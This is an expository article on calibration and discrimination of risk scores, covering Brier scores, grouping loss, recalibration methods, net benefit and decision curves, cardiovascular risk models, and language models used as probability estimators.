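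Taken literally, though, the condition is too strict. The tool with scores of 12.6%, 26.2% and 72.3% is slightly miscalibrated, so requiring exact calibration would exclude it and keep the constant. Yet the tool's Brier score is 0.163, nearly as good as the three-band score's and much better than the constant's 0.210. No tool estimated from real data is exactly calibrated, so people need a way to weigh a small calibration error against a large gain in sharpness, which a proper scoring rule provides.

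Sharpness measured by variance can also conflict with AUC. For example, suppose the two-band tool whose ROC curve crosses that of the three-band score gives the 150 people in its top band and the 850 in its bottom band their observed rates of 86.7% and 20%. Its Brier score is then 0.153, better than the three-band score's 0.162, although its AUC is lower. For calibrated scores, AUC depends on the average gap between two people's scores, while the Brier score depends on the average *squared* gap, which gives more weight to the large gap between 20% and 86.7%.

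DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement ordering shows when such conflicts cannot happen. If one calibrated score is at least as refined as another, it does at least as well on every proper scoring rule. DeGroot gives a practical test using the *Lorenz curve*, which economists draw to show the share of total income earned by the poorest people. For a risk score, people are sorted from lowest to highest score, and the curve shows the share of all expected reoffenders who are in the lowest 10%, 20% and so on. The more refined score's curve is never above the other's.

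| Share of people, lowest scores first | Reoffenders among them, three-band score | Reoffenders among them, two-band tool |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| 80% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 85% | 65.0% | 56.7% |

The curves cross at 80%, so neither score is more refined than the other. Any single number that ranks the two must give more weight to picking out either low-risk people or high-risk people.

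### Different risks behind the same score

A good Brier score doesn't show how much better a tool could be. The three-band score predicts a 70% risk for everyone in its high band, but, as in the earlier example, half of them may be under 25 and reoffend at a rate of 85%, while the older half reoffend at 55%.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the resulting loss, called the *grouping loss*. In their example, a cancer score of 60% is calibrated, but some patients with that score are certain to have cancer and others have a 20% chance. Any strictly proper scoring rule splits into a calibration loss, the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss that would remain even if the forecaster knew everyone's true risk. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average squared gap between a person's true risk and the average true risk of people with the same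 score. In the high band the gap is 15 points for everybody, so this band contributes 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. A tool that separated the two age groups would lower the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.1575 and raise the AUC from 0.767 to 0.774.

The constant score has zero calibration loss, but at least 0.048 of its Brier score of 0.210 is grouping loss, because it ignores the differences between the three bands. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the information people could observe and the information the score uses.

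Someone who looks only at scores and outcomes cannot detect this loss. DeGroot describes two experts who always give an event either a 25% or a 75% chance. In 16 typical cases, both say 25% once, both say 75% nine times, and they disagree six times. The event happens whenever they agree and never when they disagree. The first expert says 25% in four cases, one of which has the event, and 75% in twelve cases, nine of which have it, so he is calibrated, as is the second. Neither is very informative alone, but someone who hears both can predict every case perfectly, because the event is certain even when both say 25%.

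Recalibration does not remove this loss either. Finding it requires other facts about the people who share a score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to divide cases with similar scores by their other features, then compare the outcome rates of the resulting groups. They build the groups on one half of the data and measure the rates on the other, so that chance differences in the first half do not inflate the estimate. They also subtract the differences caused by combining unequal scores in a bin. The result is a lower bound on the loss, since people within a group may still have different risks.

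They applied the method to 15 image-recognition models trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the models had a substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration, on 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos or origami depicting the same kinds of object. One model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on average after recalibration but strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. On ordinary photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had a grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training, but there was no evidence of one on the five it had seen. Average calibration may therefore be least informative about individual cases when those cases are unfamiliar to the model. However, the method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, so a result near zero may only mean that the tree did not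 find the right division.

A Brier score of 0.162 does not measure how much of the error a better tool could remove. If people in the same band all have the same true risk, the three-band score is already as good as possible. If their risks differ, a better tool could exist, but nobody can tell how much better without finding the facts that distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people within a band.

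### When some errors matter more than others

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, object that the Brier score ignores what people will do with a prediction. They imagine cancer patients of whom 20% have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. If surgeons miss it, the cancer returns. If they remove the nodes unnecessarily, the harm is relatively small. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, which corresponds to a threshold of 5%. For 1,000 patients, two tests give these results:

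| Test | Missed cases | Unnecessary operations | Total harm, in unnecessary operations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 50% | 10 | 400 | 590 | 0.410 |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 95% | 100 | 40 | 1,940 | 0.140 |
| Operate on everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.800 |
| Operate on no one | 200 | 0 | 3,800 | 0.200 |

The Brier scores here treat a positive test as a prediction of 100% and a negative one as 0%. The test with the much better Brier score does more than three times as much harm, and even operating on everyone would be better than using it. This mismatch arises partly because a yes-or-no test is a badly calibrated forecast. Replacing 100% and 0% with the observed rates after each test result changes the Brier scores to 0.139 and 0.117, which are much closer, but the more harmful test still has the better score.

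The direction of a calibration error matters too. Assel and colleagues compared two versions of a model with an AUC of 0.75, one that overestimated risk and one that underestimated it. The version that underestimated risk had the better Brier score, 0.154 against 0.171, but was worse for patients at a threshold of 5%. They recommend net benefit over the Brier score because it weights false positives by the odds of the threshold.

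The reason is that the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. Suppose that at a threshold t a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t, as in Hand's analysis of AUC. A person with score p who does not have the outcome is a false alarm at every threshold below p, and twice the average loss over all thresholds is p². A person who does have the outcome is missed at every threshold above p, and twice the average loss is (1 − p)². These are the squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average loss. Unlike AUC, it uses the same weights for every tool and so avoids Hand's objection. But half of the weight is on thresholds above 50%, which no surgeon in this example would use.

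Hoessly accepts that the Brier score can rank forecasts differently than people would. If a patient's true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score (0.10) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125), though many doctors would prefer the second. He argues that the Brier score measures how close predictions are to the true risks, and that usefulness for a particular decision is a separate question. He recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population and reporting them with a measure of calibration and a measure of usefulness.

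## Whether improving one property costs the other

Recalibrating the inflated score removes its calibration error and leaves its AUC at 0.767. Splitting the high band by age raises the AUC to 0.774 and keeps the score calibrated.

In principle, a score that gives each person their true risk, meaning the probability of the outcome given the available facts about them, is best on both calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated by definition, because a share r of the people with a true risk of r have the outcome. Flagging a person with risk r adds, on average, r true positives and 1 − r false positives, or r / (1 − r) true positives per false positive. That ratio is 9 at a risk of 90% and about 0.1 at a risk of 10%. Flagging people in order of true risk, highest first, therefore finds the most true positives for any given number of false positives. No other ranking based on the same facts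 has a higher ROC curve at any point, so none has a higher AUC.

Nobody knows the true risks, and trade-offs arise from the ways people estimate, adjust and reuse scores.

### Recalibration that keeps the ranking

*Platt scaling* is a common way to recalibrate a score for a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst fits a straight line to recorded outcomes,

log-odds of the new score = a + b × log-odds of the old score,

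and replaces every old score with the new one. As long as b is positive, the new score rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

For the inflated score, the best fit is a = −1.49 and b = 1.11. This fit changes scores of 40%, 60% and 90% to 12.6%, 26.2% and 72.3%, the scores used earlier as an example of slight miscalibration. ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.163. A small error remains because a straight line cannot pass through all three bands' observed rates.

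Temperature scaling fixes the intercept a at 0 and fits only b, so it cannot move a probability across 50%. The middle band of the inflated score would therefore stay above 50%, although only 30% of its members reoffend. The best temperature gives the three bands 45%, 55% and 74%, and ECE is still 0.25. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that the method needs an added intercept when the two outcomes are not equally common.

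With more than two possible outcomes, temperature scaling keeps each case's top answer but can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose a program gives two objects 50% each for one photograph, and for another gives one object 45% and two others 27.5% each. Scaling with b = 2, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, leaves the first confidence at 50% and raises the second from 45% to 57%.

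Recalibration can correct very large calibration errors. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a language model that they had adapted to medical notes. The model gives a probability directly, without writing out an answer. Twenty-four hours after each patient's admission, it estimated the chance that the patient would die in hospital, using records from the year up to that point. Its AUC was 0.926, but its average estimate was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. ECE was 0.286, equal to the gap between those two percentages, so almost all the errors were overestimates. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.007 and left the AUC at 0.926.

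With only 50 patients to fit the line, ECE was still about 0.03, though predicting a 0% risk for everybody would have given 0.026. A smaller model in the same test, Qwen3.5-2B, had an ECE of 0.02 without recalibration but an AUC of only 0.711. A hospital that chose by ECE before recalibrating would have picked the smaller model.

The same method can correct scores that are too extreme. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the risk of appendicitis in children. At a hospital in Regensburg, the tool had an AUC of 0.982 and a calibration intercept close to 0, but its calibration slope was 0.513, so its log-odds were about twice as far apart as they should have been. Logistic recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the observed rates without changing the ranking. The analysis was exploratory, so the improvement may be smaller for new patients.

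### Methods that create ties

Some recalibration methods change the ranking. Isotonic regression, for example, maps scores to observed rates but never gives a higher score a lower value. If people scored at 32% reoffend less often than people scored at 28%, it pools the two groups and gives everyone in them the same value.

Pooling cannot lower AUC on the data it was fitted to, because it only merges groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. It can lower AUC for new people if the wrong order arose by chance. Suppose the middle band of the running example consists of 200 people with a score of 28% and a true rate of 27%, and 200 with a score of 32% and a true rate of 33%. In a sample of this size, the observed order would be reversed by chance about one time in ten. Isotonic regression would then give both groups a score of about 30%, which would lower AUC by 0.006, equivalent to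 1,200 of the 210,000 pairs. If the true rates were in reverse order, pooling would raise AUC by the same amount.

*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in a model that forecasts diseases from the health records of about 1.3 million patients. Isotonic regression calibrated the model's forecasts, but the ties it created lowered the AUC for dementia. According to Berta and colleagues, isotonic regression preserves the convex hull of the ROC curve, which is the curve with any dents bridged by straight lines. This limits the loss, and an analyst who needs both properties can use the original score to rank people and the recalibrated one to state their risk.

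Agencies create much larger groups of tied scores when they publish only a few risk levels. Merging the middle and high bands of the three-band score lowered its AUC from 0.767 to 0.690, although the merged score was perfectly calibrated. A prison service that uses PATTERN's four levels loses any information in the point totals about differences within a level. It can keep that information by recording the totals too.

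When there are many possible answers, recalibration can also change which one has the highest probability. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews recalibration methods for image classifiers and similar models. Many of these methods do not keep the order of the probabilities within each case, and this often lowers accuracy, as histogram binning did in Chidambaram and Ge's test. Some also remap each answer's probability separately, so the new values no longer add up to 100%, and rescaling them can undo part of the calibration.

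### How training can favour one property

Huang and colleagues also discuss methods that change a model's training to make it less overconfident. These methods tend to give lower accuracy than training for accuracy alone. *CURA* (2026), a method for predicting patients' risks from clinical notes, adds a term to the training loss that links a model's uncertainty to its errors. It keeps the ordinary loss as well, because a model could otherwise minimise the new term by predicting uniform, uninformative probabilities.

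A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because it rewards both properties. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained the language model gpt-oss-120b to forecast events such as a blood transfusion or a death during a hospital stay. They used the log score, the negative of log loss, as the reward. On 500 new questions, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.040 and AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.799.

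Before training, the model ranked cases far better than a constant forecast of 24.8%, but it was so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was barely lower, at 0.1994 against 0.1996. Training lowered the model's Brier score to 0.145. GPT-5, without special training, did about as well as the trained model, with an ECE of 0.042 and an AUC of 0.795.

Even with a proper scoring rule, calibration and discrimination may be best at different points in training. Developers usually train a model by making many passes through the same data, and stop when the loss on separate validation data is lowest. Berta and colleagues split this loss into calibration error and *refinement error*, the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. For the Brier score, refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.162 for both the three-band score and the inflated score.

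In an imaginary training run, the two errors might develop like this:

| Passes through the data | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.158 | 0.190 |

The total Brier score is lowest after 20 passes, but calibration is better after 10 and refinement is better after 30. Stopping at 20 and then recalibrating gives a score of about 0.166. Stopping at 30 and recalibrating gives about 0.158, although the model looked worst at 30 before recalibration.

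Berta and colleagues found this pattern when they trained an image classifier on a standard set of photographs. They explain that once a model separates its training cases well, it can reduce its training loss further by making more extreme predictions. Those predictions are overconfident on new cases, while the model may still be getting better at telling cases apart.

In their theoretical example, a simple linear model, refinement error depends only on how closely the model's weights point in the right direction. They call this the model's expertise. Calibration error also depends on the size of the weights, which sets the model's confidence. The model is calibrated when its confidence equals its expertise, but training does not guarantee that the two match.

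They solve this by applying temperature scaling to the validation data after every pass and choosing the pass with the lowest loss after scaling. They tested the method on two image models and three image datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. It gave a lower log loss on test data than ordinary stopping followed by temperature scaling. On tabular data, it helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, and often improved accuracy and AUC as well. Results were noisier on small or easy datasets. The conflict therefore matters mainly to developers who do not recalibrate after training.

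### Moving a score to a new population

When an agency uses a score in a new place, the score may keep its calibration but lose discrimination, or the reverse. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that which property it keeps depends on whether the score predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

A model that forecasts heart attacks from age and diabetes predicts an effect from its causes. Suppose a diabetes clinic sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor, but patients with the same age and condition have the same risk in both places. A model that gives the correct risk for each combination of predictors is then calibrated in both. Its AUC can change because the clinic's patients may be more or less alike in risk than the family doctor's. The same happened with the three-band score in the earlier example,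 where a prison released only people from the low and middle bands.

Diagnosis usually means inferring a disease from its effects, such as symptoms or test results. Suppose a blood test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have the disease, those who test positive have a 90% risk and those who test negative have a 10% risk. A doctor then uses the same test to screen 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. It is positive for 18 of them and for 98 of the others, so a positive result means a risk of only 15.5%. The clinic's probabilities are far too high for this group. But the AUC is 0.9 in both places, because the test's rates of positive results in people with and without the disease are the same.

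In this second case, the doctor can recalibrate just by subtracting 3.89, the difference between the log-odds of a 50% and a 2% base rate, from the log-odds of the prediction. This turns the 90% into 15.5%.

Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the share of smokers changes, both calibration and discrimination can get worse.

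van Amsterdam tested the theory on published studies of models for heart disease, comparing each model's original AUC with its AUC in later studies of other patients. The data covered 342 models and 1,170 later studies. The relative change in AUC had a variance about 8.2 times as large for models that forecast future outcomes as for models that diagnose current disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 15.1. This agrees with the theory, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic. The data contained no figures on calibration, so half of the prediction remains untested.

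The proof for forecasts also requires strong calibration, meaning that the forecast equals the true risk for every combination of predictors. The three-band score is not strongly calibrated in the earlier example, where people under 25 in the high band reoffend at a rate of 85% and older people at 55%. In a prison where three quarters of the high band are under 25, 77.5% of the band would reoffend, but the score would still be 70%. Few real models are strongly calibrated, so recalibration may be necessary in a new place even if all the predictors are causes of the outcome.

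van Amsterdam draws a surprising conclusion for people who test models in several hospitals. If both calibration and AUC stay the same everywhere, this is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the hospitals' patients were probably too similar for a real test. If one changes and the other does not, the result is more reassuring. Developers can also choose their predictors with this in mind, using mostly causes if they need stable probabilities and mostly effects if they need a stable ranking.

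### Language models as risk scorers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate the risk of an outcome without being trained to predict it. They are a good test of whether calibration and discrimination conflict, because they often rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities, and people can obtain the estimates in different ways.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models on US census data from 160,000 people. The models were given ten facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version, the question was multiple choice, and the score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answer letters. In the other, the model gave a number between 0 and 1. The researchers compared the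 models with two conventional methods trained on 1.5 million other people, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Model | Question | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | number | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | multiple choice | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
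| Gemma 7B, base | multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | multiple choice | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | none | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | none | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so a constant score of 37% would have had a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini had a slightly worse Brier score when asked a multiple-choice question, despite its AUC of 0.85. Asking it for a number instead greatly improved its calibration and lowered its AUC by 0.02. The change also improved calibration and lowered AUC for most instruction-tuned models, and AUC fell on four of the study's five tasks.

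An analyst with outcome data could avoid this apparent trade-off by applying Platt scaling to the multiple-choice scores, which would keep the AUC at 0.85 and remove much of the calibration error. Asking for a number is useful when no outcome data exist. Part of the loss in AUC may come from ties, because the researchers read only a couple of digits from each answer.

*Instruction tuning* is further training that makes a model follow requests, as a chatbot does. The study tested eight models with and without it. With multiple-choice questions, tuning raised AUC in six of the eight and left it unchanged in two, but worsened ECE in six. Base models gave nearly everybody a score close to 50%, while tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. Tuning the larger Llama model made its scores more extreme without raising AUC. Gemma 7B ranked people much better after tuning, but the tuned version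 predicted a high income for everyone.

Cruz and colleagues found one error that is harder to correct. Two of the tuned models gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than those of Asian people with the same chance of a high income. A single remapping cannot remove this gap, because it gives everyone with the same score the same new score. Remapping each group separately can, but this improvement in calibration would also change how people from different groups rank against each other.

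Later studies tested whether these results hold for other tasks and newer models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used 316 prediction tasks created from 31 datasets on subjects including finance, medicine and transport. Across the datasets, GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, while a small Llama model had a median AUC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17. AUC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others, even within the same dataset.

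Cruz and colleagues had found that tuned models were overconfident, with scores too close to 0% and 100%. Ren and colleagues instead often found that a model ranked people well but overestimated, or underestimated, the risk for nearly everyone in a dataset. This is the same kind of error as in the inflated score, and recalibrating with an intercept can mostly correct it. But recalibration requires outcome data, and people often use language models because they have none.

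Lee and colleagues compared MedJev with Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was developed from, on five hospital tasks. They also trained XGBoost on up to 1,000 patients per task.

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-9B: AUC, ECE | MedJev: AUC, ECE | MedJev's ECE after recalibration | XGBoost: AUC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.899, 0.43 | 0.926, 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.902, 0.01 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.664, 0.35 | 0.688, 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.719, 0.06 |
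| Readmission within 30 days | 0.650, 0.37 | 0.671, 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.684, 0.05 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.756, 0.22 | 0.745, 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.809, 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 0.769, 0.14 | 0.742, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.824, 0.04 |

The extra training improved calibration on all five tasks. AUC rose on three and fell on two, although the fall at triage was small enough to be due to chance. After recalibration, MedJev was calibrated about as well as XGBoost or better, but XGBoost had the higher AUC on every task except predicting death. Recalibration cannot add information that a model lacks, such as how a particular hospital decides whom to admit.

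Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had panels of language models estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Each panel had five copies of one model in different expert roles and saw the results of the other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points on three sets of tasks. These figures are much lower than those in the studies above but not directly comparable, because the panels estimated success rates rather than yes-or-no outcomes for individuals.

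A low ECE did not guarantee good estimates here either. On one set of tasks, Llama-4 Maverick had a lower ECE than GPT-5.1 (3.0 points versus 4.1), but its estimates were less informative. They were wrong by 10.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5.1, and their correlation with actual success rates was 0.74, compared with 0.97 for GPT-5.1.

Language models can also estimate the chance that an answer is correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, collected answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and compared several ways of predicting which were right. On 1,953 test answers, the results were as follows:

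| Source of the probability | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the answering model | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Pinocchio, a separate model trained on past answers | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling corrected most of the calibration error and left the AUC unchanged. Isotonic regression raised the AUC, which suggests that some answers with higher stated confidence were right less often than answers with lower confidence. Even so, the recalibrated confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. Pinocchio's ECE is more than ten times the isotonic version's, but Pinocchio separates right from wrong answers far better and has a much lower Brier score.

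Hayes and colleagues then applied Pinocchio to four models whose answers it had not seen in training. Its AUC across them was 0.810, and its ECE rose to 0.259. Using 100 answers already marked right or wrong, they reduced ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression. Raising the AUC took much more data. Trained on answers from only four highly capable models, Pinocchio averaged an AUC of 0.649 on eleven unfamiliar models. Adding thousands of answers from three less capable models raised it to 0.814.

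## Which property matters for which decision

An agency with a fixed number of places to fill needs only a ranking of people by risk, but an agency that acts on everyone whose risk exceeds a stated level needs probabilities that are accurate near that level.

### Filling a fixed number of places

Suppose a supervision programme has 200 places for the 1,000 people in the running example. If it uses the three-band score, it takes the 200 people in the high band, of whom 140 reoffend. The inflated score ranks the same 200 people highest, so the programme would choose the same group. The programme could equally use uncalibrated points such as PATTERN totals. The constant score gives everyone the same number, so the programme would have to draw lots, and about 60 of the 200 people chosen would reoffend.

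Calibration also matters when people scored by different tools compete for the same places. Suppose two prisons each release 1,000 people like these, and the first uses the three-band score while the second uses the inflated score. A regional programme has 1,200 places and takes the people with the highest scores first. It fills 800 places with both high bands and the second prison's middle band, which is scored at 60%. It fills the other 400 from the second prison's low band, scored at 40%, ahead of the first prison's middle band, scored at 30%. The programme reaches 440 people who reoffend, compared with 520 if both prisons had used the three-band score.

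Medicine uses both probability thresholds and centile cutoffs. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* examines QRISK2, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Only 1.2% of women and 5.6% of men in their forties had a predicted risk of 10% or more, compared with 83.1% of women and 99.0% of men aged 60 and over. One strategy in the study therefore also counted younger people as high risk if their score was at or above the 90th centile. It selected about two and a half times as many women aged 53 or under, and men aged 47 or under, as the strategy without that rule. A centile rule picks the same people however the probabilities are scaled, but it does not show whether treating them does more good than harm.

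### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that acting on a person who would have the outcome brings a benefit B, compared with not acting, and that acting on a person who would not have it does harm H. If the person's risk is r, the expected gain from acting is

r × B − (1 − r) × H.

The gain is positive when r / (1 − r) is greater than H / B. The threshold t is the risk at which the gain is exactly zero, so

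t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B).

This gives the earlier 20% threshold for a service that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the same four-to-one ratio for a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more.

People disagree about these ratios. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, doctors from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A surgeon with a threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated, and one with a threshold of 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers. Health authorities sometimes set one threshold for everybody. The British threshold of 10% for cardiovascular risk came from economic modelling, according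 to *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*.

Some researchers instead pick the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The ADNEX guidance advises against this because the method implies that the best threshold is the base rate. In the running example, the middle band reoffends at exactly the base rate of 30%, so the index is 0.381 whether or not the service flags that band. But a service with a threshold of 20% should flag it, because 30% is well above that threshold.

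### Net benefit

*Net benefit* applies the same weighing to a whole group. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a measure that reflected clinical consequences but needed no data beyond those already used to test a model. For n people, with TP true positives and FP false positives,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t).

Net benefit is the total gain from acting, divided by B and by the number of people. A net benefit of 0.08 is worth as much as finding 80 people per 1,000 who would reoffend, with no false alarms.

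At a threshold of 50%, a false positive subtracts as much from net benefit as a true positive adds. The three-band score flags 140 people who reoffend and 60 who do not, so its net benefit is (140 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.08. The constant score flags nobody, so its net benefit is 0. The inflated score flags 260 people who reoffend and 340 who do not, so its net benefit is −0.08. A service that trusted the inflated score would do worse than one with no tool, even though the inflated score ranks people as well as the three-band score does.

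At a 20% threshold, each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. The three-band score flags the middle and high bands, and its net benefit is (260 − 340 / 4) / 1,000 = 0.175. The constant and inflated scores both flag everyone, so their net benefit is (300 − 700 / 4) / 1,000 = 0.125. The inflated score ranks people well, but that doesn't help here because even its lowest value, 40%, is above the threshold.

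The table adds two more thresholds. It also includes the overconfident tool, which predicts risks of 2%, 28% and 90% for the bands, and the two strategies that need no tool.

| | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-band score | 0.263 | 0.175 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Constant score | 0.263 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated score | 0.263 | 0.125 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 2%, 28%, 90% | 0.242 | 0.175 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
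| Flag everybody | 0.263 | 0.125 | −0.40 | −2.50 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *decision curve* plots these values over a range of thresholds. A tool is worth using at a given threshold only if it beats both flagging everybody and flagging nobody. The three-band score beats both at 20% and 50%. At 5% it leads to the same decisions as flagging everybody, and at 80% to the same decisions as flagging nobody, so the service doesn't need it at those thresholds.

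The overconfident tool has an ECE of 0.08, but it does as well as the three-band score at thresholds of 20% and 50% because its errors don't move any band across them. At 5% it wrongly excludes the low band, and at 80% it wrongly includes the high band, so at both thresholds it does worse than a constant prediction.

### Two models of cardiovascular risk

British doctors once had to choose between QRISK2 and a version of the American Framingham equation that NICE had adapted. Van Calster and colleagues compare the two models in their 2019 article to show the harm that poor calibration can do. At the 20% threshold then in use, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham equation would select 206. The Framingham equation was less useful because of its poorer calibration, even though it ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 compared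 with 0.771 for QRISK2.

The study behind this comparison does not quite support that last point. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested both models on the records of two million patients and found that QRISK2's AUC was about 0.02 higher than the Framingham equation's in both men and women. A difference in ranking that small could hardly double the number of men selected. The number doubled mainly because the Framingham equation overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at almost every age.

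Collins and Altman's other figures fit this explanation. The Framingham equation with a 20% threshold flagged about as many men as QRISK2 with a 15% threshold, and about as many of the flagged men developed the disease. The results were also similar with a 15% threshold for Framingham and a 10% threshold for QRISK2. A doctor who knew about the error could have corrected for most of it by raising the Framingham threshold.

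At the 20% threshold, QRISK2's net benefit for men was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 than the Framingham equation without treating anyone else unnecessarily. For women, QRISK2's net benefit was equivalent to finding two more cases per 1,000 than using no model, while the Framingham equation offered no gain. Collins and Altman recommended recalibrating the Framingham equation before doctors used it again. About 78% of patients had no cholesterol ratio on record, so the researchers had to estimate it.

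The patients on whom the two models disagree provide a more direct check. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, the study that introduced QRISK2, counted 46,094 people whom a modified Framingham score put above 20% and QRISK2 put below. Their observed ten-year risk was 16.6%, so about 7,650 of them would develop the disease and 38,440 would not. A 20% threshold gives each false positive a quarter of the weight of a true positive. The 38,440 false positives therefore count as 9,610, which is more than the 7,650 true positives, and treating this group does more harm than good by the standard that the threshold implies. Another 11,962 people were above 20% on QRISK2 only, and their observed risk was 23.3%. In both groups, the observed risk was on the same side of 20% as the QRISK2 prediction.

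### How often researchers check calibration

Some people use a probability to set their expectations, without applying any threshold. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering fertility treatment. A model that greatly overestimates their chance of having a baby gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples. Yet Van Calster and colleagues report that systematic reviews of medical models have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

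The imbalance is especially clear in *survival analysis*, which predicts when an event will happen. Researchers often use the *C-index*, a version of AUC for event times. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Comparing pairs is harder than with yes-or-no outcomes because of *censoring*, where the study ends or a person leaves it before the event has happened.

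Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% relied on measures that did not fit the papers' own aims. Several papers set out to predict the time of an event but reported mainly the C-index. A model that predicts twice the true time for every event would still have a perfect C-index. Lillelund and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which more than 80% of studies used the C-index as their main measure.

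da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, looked for the problem in published models outside medicine. They rebuilt models from three papers, on hard-drive failures, defaults on loans between individuals, and people who stop using online communities. None of the three papers had reported a measure of calibration or a proper scoring rule. da Silva and Alvares applied a test called *D-calibration* to the seven models they rebuilt. If a model's survival probabilities are right, a tenth of all failures should happen while the predicted chance of survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. All seven models failed the test, including a hard-drive model with a C-index of 0.96.

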